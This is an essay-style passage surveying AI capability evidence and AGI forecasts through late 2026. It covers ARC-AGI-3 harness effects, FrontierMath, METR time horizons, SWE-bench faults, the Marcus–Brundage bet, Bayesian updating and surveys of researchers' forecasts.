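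ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver into a small game without instructions. The solver has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The scored games are secret, so nobody can memorise them (ARC Prize, 2026). People can solve all of them. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

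Some models still do far worse in the new format. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap suggests that much of its skill at grid puzzles came from practice. The largest models recovered in only about five months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

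The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness sends the model new requests as the game goes on. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning between requests, so Astra kept only the notes it had chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning as well, and condenses the older part of the conversation when it gets too long.

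Memory mattered more than anything else the testers varied. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when they set its reasoning effort to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than Astra's best score without the adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Which score is right depends on the question. The people who took the test kept their memories between moves, so 99.9% is the fairer comparison with them. The standard score is the one to use for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions too. The mistake is to mix them. Many outlets, including TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, supplies the later standard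 scores, which vary far more from model to model than the adapter scores do:

| Model, with month of 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize also counted moves. It had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need far more exploration than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a surprise for anyone who thought language models can't learn from a handful of tries. But the count leaves out the computation Astra used and all the training it had before it played.

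The puzzles are limited evidence of general ability. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), the computer scientist Ben Recht says of an earlier version that "there's nothing about ARC that's general." Faisal reports that a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The network is thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, and nobody would expect it to do a lawyer's job. ARC Prize says that the games, unlike the outside world, have fixed rules and closed goals, and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. It plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

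### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The problems in Tier 4, the top level, are about as hard as research problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%, and Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems are now so easy for the best models that their scores no longer separate them.

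There are two reasons to be wary of that number. Science News reports that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to the problems while it was building an earlier model, o3. And in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. The errors probably held scores down before the correction, since a model that solved a problem correctly wouldn't match a wrong answer.

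Neither worry applies to problems that nobody had solved, because there was no answer to leak. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP, which says that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but can't be computed efficiently. Both proofs are in Lean, the proof-checking language. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's has passed three independently written checkers, but that there is no public record yet of a full review by human mathematicians. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has also used Claude to cut the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That makes review easier, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the conjecture means, because a checker can only confirm that the conclusion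 follows.

If even some of these proofs hold up, it will be very hard to defend Goertzel's 2023 claim about ChatGPT, that such a network only rearranges pieces of human knowledge. Anyone who still defended it would have to say that mathematicians mostly do the same. The proofs can't show how well these systems do on problems where no checker exists.

### How long a task, and how reliably

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by the length of the jobs they can do. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

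P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, and t is the time that people need for the task. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long.

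By then METR was running out of tasks. Its collection had only 19 that take people more than eight hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks, one lucky or unlucky run moves the estimate a long way, and a model that solved all 19 could have a horizon of 20 hours or of 200. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements beyond that length are unreliable with its current tasks. So nobody can tell from these figures whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

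The same curve also has bad news for the enthusiasts. Half the time is a low standard for paid work. Raise the requirement from 50% to 80%, and the time a leading model can work falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). (Huxiu gives the figures while discussing GPT-6, but 12 hours is METR's figure for Opus 4.6, so the pair probably belongs to that model.) Those two points fix the curve, with b at about 0.6, and we can work out what it implies for stricter standards:

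| Required success rate | Longest task on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The last rows are extrapolations and too uncertain to rely on, because when the required success rate is very high, a single task with a broken marking script can make a perfect model appear unreliable. Still, the table shows how the same system can astonish a mathematician, who can throw away nine failed proofs and keep the tenth, and exasperate an office manager, who has to deal with any mistakes in letters already sent.

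The gap between today's model's 80% horizon of 70 minutes and its 50% horizon of 12 hours is about 3.4 doublings. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If that continues and the curve keeps its shape, in a little over a year a model will succeed 80% of the time at tasks where today's succeeds 50% of the time. The same calculation for 99% gives nearly four years. Neither estimate suggests that the gap is permanent, though both depend on a trend that METR can no longer measure properly.

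Newer models are more reliable but far from trustworthy. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five of its attempts in a test with real spreadsheets and reports. If the questions were equally hard, that would mean about 91% on each attempt. Marcus's prediction of December 2022 therefore stands. In it, he gave no hint that four years later models would be making mistakes while doing a day's work rather than a few minutes' worth.

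### Faulty tests and finished work

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

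These faults distort scores in opposite directions. A correct answer can be marked wrong on about 82 of the 500 problems, so a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the accepted fixes might score only 84%. A model that memorized those fixes from its training data can score higher. A high score is therefore partly a sign of contamination, while a model with a middling score may be more skilled than it appears. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value. Critics who had said the scores were inflated were partly right, but the audit doesn't support the idea that models can't program.

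A sounder test is to look at results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code was evidently only part of the job, and somebody still had to decide what to build, combine the parts and find people who wanted the product. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind with the rent and granted staff leave without question, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

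Higher scores also don't always mean a more useful assistant. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". He still uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

One cause may be that the models still don't learn from their work. In the ARC games, Astra invented a compact notation in which an entry such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a plan for moving parts of a mechanism. This was a clever solution to an unfamiliar problem, but Huxiu points out that Astra couldn't reuse it, because nothing carried over from one game to the next. A person who had played fifty such games would start the next one with a method already worked out.

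### Scaling or additions

In 2022 people who thought AGI was near pointed to increases in model size, training text and computation. All three have grown since, but the systems of 2026 also have parts that the first ChatGPT lacked.

The most important is reinforcement learning on long stretches of reasoning, which arrived with OpenAI's reasoning models in September 2024. ARC Prize (2025) considers these systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs" and says that AGI will need still more new ideas. Another is the use of tools, such as Lean, which the proofs depend on. In one set-up where Astra could run its own code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. Several contest entries use what the ARC researchers call a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets a signal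 about how good it is, and revises it repeatedly. The contest's best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning system ran on open-source AI without internet access, so it couldn't use the big companies' latest models.

Memory is the one addition whose effect we can separate from the rest, because ARC Prize tested the same network with and without it. It accounts for the 37 points between Astra's two scores, but it doesn't fully explain how high those scores are. In July OpenAI had tried the same two settings, retained reasoning and condensed history, on the previous model, Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the gain, but three times Sol's 7.8% is only about 23%, and Astra with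 the adapter never scored below 96%. Most of that difference must come from the network and how OpenAI trained it. The company credits "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without saying how much each contributed.

Even with full information, it would be hard to divide the credit between scaling and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning depends on what scaling has already achieved. It can only reward correct solutions that the model produces. In 1,000 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will produce about ten correct solutions to learn from, while one that succeeds once in a million will probably produce none. A better language model therefore makes reinforcement learning possible, and reinforcement learning then gives it abilities that training on more text alone might never have produced.

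This counts against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's comparison of GPT-4 with ENIAC, which implied that the conceptual work was over and only engineering remained. If much of the later progress came from added reasoning methods, ChatGPT by itself was weaker evidence that artificial general intelligence was close than its admirers thought, because they judged it by its fluency and it lacked those methods.

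This isn't much comfort to the sceptics, though. Marcus and Davis expected AGI to be a few paradigm shifts away, which people took to mean a long time. Perhaps reasoning models were one of those shifts. If so, it came only eleven months after Marcus and Davis wrote, from the same company and built on the same kind of network.

Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols and models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra writes down objects, rules and plans in symbolic form. He has a point about the value of symbols, but he had expected that engineers would have to build such machinery in, and according to ARC Prize, Astra generated its notation itself. Marcus also fairly complains that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how Astra works internally.

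### "AGI has arrived"

At the press briefing for Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In a later interview he said that for him personally, "I do think we're there." Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived."

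Neither man said what he meant by AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, Huxiu reported that he said the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was more of a spiritual concept. Declaring AGI once had consequences under that agreement, but a fixed term has replaced the clause, so OpenAI can now make the claim without triggering them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Huang's company sells the chips that such models run on.

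Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) adds that Marcus finds Astra's progress real in some areas, such as programming, but short of the usual definitions of AGI. The Australian researchers whom Information Age consulted also rejected the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thinks it is false, and is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks nobody can judge the claim, because AGI has no stable definition.

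OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Astra's published results don't show that it does. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. The obvious test to cite would have been OpenAI's own GDPval, which compares models with professionals at their own work, but EconoTimes (2026), in an article on Astra's two ARC scores, notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for the model.

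The AGI Society, which organises the yearly AGI conferences, took the claim more seriously than most and looked for ways to test it. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds no generally accepted test, and compares Astra's results against many that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game; Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it has to do the jobs that people are paid for. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and it notes that Astra has not been tested on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

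Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. It is impressive if one system writes proofs and another plays unfamiliar games, but that doesn't mean one system can do both. People tended to overlook this distinction in the excitement of that autumn.

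### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, published ten tasks and a bet. They agree that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They drew the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists, leaving out physical ones such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

| Level | Tasks |
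| --- | --- |
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most proficient people | Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer; write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar; make a Nobel-level scientific discovery; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

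Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. A single program doesn't have to do all the tasks, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The bet, however, is about whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. Film-watching has little commercial value, so the lack of a public demonstration is weak evidence that a model can't do it.

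Several tasks look close. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 resemble the video-game task, though the ARC games are small and abstract, and "almost any new video game" covers far more. The work in Lean is relevant to the last task, but the judges would want 20 successes out of 20 on other people's proofs from different areas of mathematics, and a system that formalises its own proofs hasn't yet shown it can do that. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months, but the results were imperfect and the bet requires bug-free code. The literary tasks seem furthest off. In late November, Mowshowitz judged that the models "remain remarkably bad at" writing.

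Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The terms partly support this. The first two rows of the table contain six tasks, so eight successes must include at least two from the third row, and very few people could manage even one of those. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote, sets a milder standard. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, gives each a weight of 10%, and doesn't require winning any prizes. One of the ten is storing new long-term memories, so a model that learned nothing after its training could score at most 90%.

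A system might therefore fail the bet even if it matched most people at most mental work, and it could pass without being able to remember what happened the week before. Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and by his own count he was right by a comfortable margin. The bet runs for another year, and the judges may take months after that to decide.

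## How far the chatbots should move a forecast of AGI

People who believed in early November 2022 that AGI was decades away, and then tried ChatGPT, had to decide how much to revise that belief. Later events don't settle how much they should have revised it, because a good estimate uses only what people know when they make it. Probability theory gives a rule for the size of the revision, and surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release show how much researchers actually changed their forecasts.

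### The calculation

The rule is Bayes' theorem, and it is easiest to apply to odds. A 10% probability that AGI arrives within a decade is the same as odds of 1 to 9. After a new observation, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if AGI is less than a decade away than if it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For example, suppose that in 2022 there were 100 equally likely futures, and AGI arrived within a decade in 10 of them. Suppose also that a chatbot like ChatGPT appeared in 5 of those 10 futures and in 9 of the other 90. The chatbot would have a 50% chance of appearing if AGI was within a decade and a 10% chance if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Someone who sees such a chatbot must be in one of the 14 futures that contain it, and AGI arrives within the decade in 5 of those, or 36%.

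| Likelihood ratio | Chatbot appears, AGI within a decade | Chatbot appears, AGI later or never | New probability of AGI within a decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 5 of 10 | 41 of 90 | 11% |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 22.5 of 90 | 18% |
| 5 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 36% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and the ratio a person chooses depends on what they already believe about minds and machines.

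A ratio near 1.1 suits someone who thinks that language and thought are separate abilities and that AGI needs discoveries nobody has made. On this view, a network trained on enough text was bound to become fluent eventually, whatever the state of the rest of AI, so ChatGPT is about as informative as Deep Blue's win at chess. A ratio of 5 suits someone who agrees with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that language models are already general systems. That person would expect a chatbot like ChatGPT to appear a few years before AGI, and would find it odd if AGI then took until 2090.

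A ratio of about 2 suits someone who finds the breadth surprising but thinks reliability is a separate problem of unknown difficulty. Baum and Villasenor took roughly this view in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (July 2023), writing that AGI may still be far off but that the growing abilities of such systems suggest progress towards it. The ratio would be below 1 for someone who agrees with Chollet that language models have set AGI back.

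The choice between 1.1 and 5 depends largely on whether getting from ChatGPT to AGI takes only grind or also insight. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes the two. Grind means hard work and resources, and project managers can often predict how long it will take on projects other than their own. Insight means new ideas, and nobody knows how to predict when those will come. The paper's example of a goal that needs insight is solving the Riemann hypothesis. ChatGPT's appearance was strong evidence about the date of AGI if only grind remained, but weak evidence if several insights were missing.

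The starting probability matters as much as the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts at 1% and applies a ratio of 5 ends up at 5%, while someone who starts at 40% and applies a ratio of 1.1 ends up at 42%. They still disagree widely about AGI, even though the first person took ChatGPT as much stronger evidence. Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible, start at zero, so no likelihood ratio can raise their forecast.

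How far a forecast should move also depends on what the person already knew. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, and ChatGPT's main novelty was that its answers were usable, so researchers who had followed the field had less to learn from it than the general public did. A newcomer learned of several years of progress at once and could reasonably make a larger revision. The danger is counting the same news repeatedly. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, and anyone who already expected a better successor should have revised their forecast only as far as GPT-4 exceeded that expectation. Someone who doubles the odds at each of three launches goes from 10% to 47%, even if the second and third were just what they expected after the first.

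### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The second ran in the summer of 2022 and the third in October 2023, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 happened to come out between them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of both surveys.

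The surveys cover two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both milestones concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it. The table takes the first survey's sample from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2024 dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Each date is the year by which the respondents' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

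| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years up to 2022, which included the release of GPT-3, and by 13 years in the next 15 months or so. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues, while the earlier ones had used two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

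We can estimate the likelihood ratio implied by the researchers' forecasts. In 2022, their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. In 2023, they gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Going from 33% to 50% doubles the odds, so as a group they updated as if the likelihood ratio were about 2. That update reflects everything they had seen in the meantime, including GPT-4, so the part due to ChatGPT alone must be smaller.

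The dates are much less reliable than the shift. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, hardly any occupation should be left for people. Yet the 2023 respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and in 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and don't know the cause. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking hard about a job that is difficult to automate may make full automation seem further away. A newspaper could cite the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2042, or by 2098.

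Even a small change in wording has a large effect on the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asked the other half how likely it would be in 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the shift between 2022 and 2023. But the shift appears under both wordings, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years given by the combined answers in 2022. So the surveys are better evidence that researchers now expect HLMI sooner than of when it will arrive.

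Their forecasts for specific tasks hardly moved. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date became one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later. This is partly because respondents had already expected most of the tasks within about a decade, so those dates couldn't move 13 years earlier. The small change still suggests that the researchers changed their minds more about the distant goal than about these nearer tasks.

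Survey results also depend on who answers. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. An older survey, conducted about a decade before ChatGPT and reported by Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, was probably biased the other way. Its median respondent gave even odds of HLMI around 2040 to 2050, on a somewhat easier definition. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three conferences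 and likewise found that those at the one on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty. After ChatGPT, the wider field gave roughly the same dates as a group with many AGI enthusiasts had given ten years earlier.

### A forecast that moves both ways

Surveys come out slowly. AI Impacts collected answers for its 2024 survey that December and published them in September 2026, so the answers predate most of the results in mathematics and on unfamiliar puzzles. Forecasts on the website Metaculus change faster because its volunteers can revise them at any time. One question there asks when a single system will, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners and assemble a model car from instructions. The median answer was around 2040 when ChatGPT appeared and fell to the early 2030s in the months after GPT-4. It was about 2031 at the end of 2024, about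 2033 a year later, and October 2032 by July 2026.

It is a good sign when a forecast of AGI's arrival moves both earlier and later over time. If forecasters can tell that their next revision will bring the date closer, they already have a reason to bring it closer now. So a well-run forecast should be about as likely to move earlier as later after the next piece of news, and one that only moves one way has probably lagged behind the evidence.

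### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, so the result doesn't show that most researchers think AGI is far away, although sceptics often cite it as if it did. Goertzel, for one, doubted language models and still thought AGI was close.

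Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the figures from an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews of 103 people who had published on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
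| AGI within two years | 24.3% |
| AGI in three to five years | 19.4% |
| AGI is impossible | 3.9% |
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |

The first three rows add up to 66%, and 52.4% say a breakthrough is needed. Those figures total 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have given both answers. Presumably they expect the breakthrough soon. The poll is too small to show how common this combination is in the field.

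### Forecasts in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026. He told The Wall Street Journal's magazine, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." By the reasoning above, if he expects his estimate to keep moving nearer, he should already have moved it further. He also lists abilities that are still missing, including learning from experience, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, so his date assumes that developers will solve all of these within about two years.

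The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists gave a very different answer. In the Institute's June 2026 update, the median expert forecast AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate predictions, said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave that a median chance of 80%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Part of the gap with Hassabis comes from the Institute's definition of AGI, which requires a system to beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

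There is some evidence that the panel is too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports its members' 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 81%, and another quarter only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are both Millennium Prize Problems, and if either of the solutions reported in the autumn of 2026 holds up, AI solved one 14 years before that date. The panel would then have been too cautious about mathematics, where a computer can check the work, but it could still be right about other professional work.

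A forecast of a single year also leaves out how unsure a careful forecaster is. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. AI that speeds up AI research could bring the date forward. A shortage of computing power from about 2028, or models never becoming able to learn on the job, could push it back. He leaves the remaining 25% for later dates, mainly in case he is fundamentally wrong about everything. Someone with this forecast partly agrees with both Hassabis and the Institute's panel.

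Some sceptics put the chance of AGI by the early 2030s below 0.1%. They argue that developers test models mostly on tasks that software can mark, that the models disappoint in paid work, and that AGI will need a new method that nobody could discover and turn into a working system within seven years. They also set a demanding standard for AGI, which must be as reliable as a person and learn from as few examples.

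The weak point is the seven years. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of language models, and seven years later its successors were passing graduate exams in many subjects. That progress makes odds of one in a thousand hard to defend, even though it doesn't show that the next method will reach AGI as quickly. A forecaster who gives such odds should expect to be wrong about only one such claim in a thousand. The points about testing and paid work support a low probability better than they support a tiny one.

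### The record of past predictions

Nobody who has predicted the date of AGI has a record that justifies a precise forecast. Armstrong and colleagues studied a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012 and concluded that the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI looked little better than random guesses. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so the experts agreed with one another about as little as the non-experts did.

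More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The pattern held for experts, non-experts and predictions that had already failed. That distance is convenient because it is near enough to interest people and too far off for anyone to check soon. AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away in 2024, and the Institute's median expert in 2026 gives a date of 2050, which is 24 years away. In 2016 and 2022 the researchers' dates had been about 45 and 38 years away, outside that range. We can't tell from the surveys whether the researchers moved their dates because of the evidence or drifted towards the distance at which people have often placed AGI.

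Research on expert judgement suggests why the record is so poor. Experts do well at repetitive tasks in which they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the answer the next day, hundreds of times a year, but someone who predicts AGI in 20 years gets at most one answer, too late for it to help. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tries to supply this feedback by asking for specific, measurable predictions and scoring them as the dates pass. The scores can show who is good at short-term forecasts about AI, but people who are good at predicting next year's test scores may not be good at predicting what AI will do by 2050.

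Credentials are a poor substitute for such a record. In 1955 four leading scientists, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten carefully chosen people could make significant progress in two months on getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted that the optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by any reasonable measure, but Dreyfus turned out to be right. He is only one outsider, though, and historians remember him because he was right. In 2016 Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, which is a reason for caution about his change of mind over AGI in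 2023.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend forecasting with wider margins of error, and they trust models that break a problem into parts more than anyone's overall impression. METR's measurements of task length are closer to such a model than most of the evidence in 2022 was, because if a forecast based on them fails, anyone can see which assumption was wrong. Forecasters must still use judgement to extrapolate from long software tasks to most human work.

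### Forecasters with something to sell

The leaders of AI companies have an obvious interest in saying that AGI is close, because it makes it easier to raise money, hire researchers and get ministers' attention. Baum and Villasenor quote Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who called the "sparks" paper about GPT-4 an example of companies "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches". Hassabis has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That is a more respectable motive than selling a product, but it also gives him a reason to sound more certain than he is.

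How much to discount such forecasts depends on the likelihood ratio. If a company head would be almost as likely to announce that AGI is near when it is far away, the announcement is nearly worthless as evidence. A change in one person's forecast is stronger evidence. Hassabis said five to ten years in December 2025 and later said two or three. His interests were much the same both times, so they alone don't easily explain the difference.

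Company staff expect faster progress than outsiders do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Financial interest could explain this, but so could recruitment, since people who already think AGI is near are more likely to apply for a job building it. Company researchers also learn of some advances before outsiders do, as OpenAI's staff did with the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Academics have interests too, because some have spent their careers on rival methods, and public sceptics have reputations to protect.

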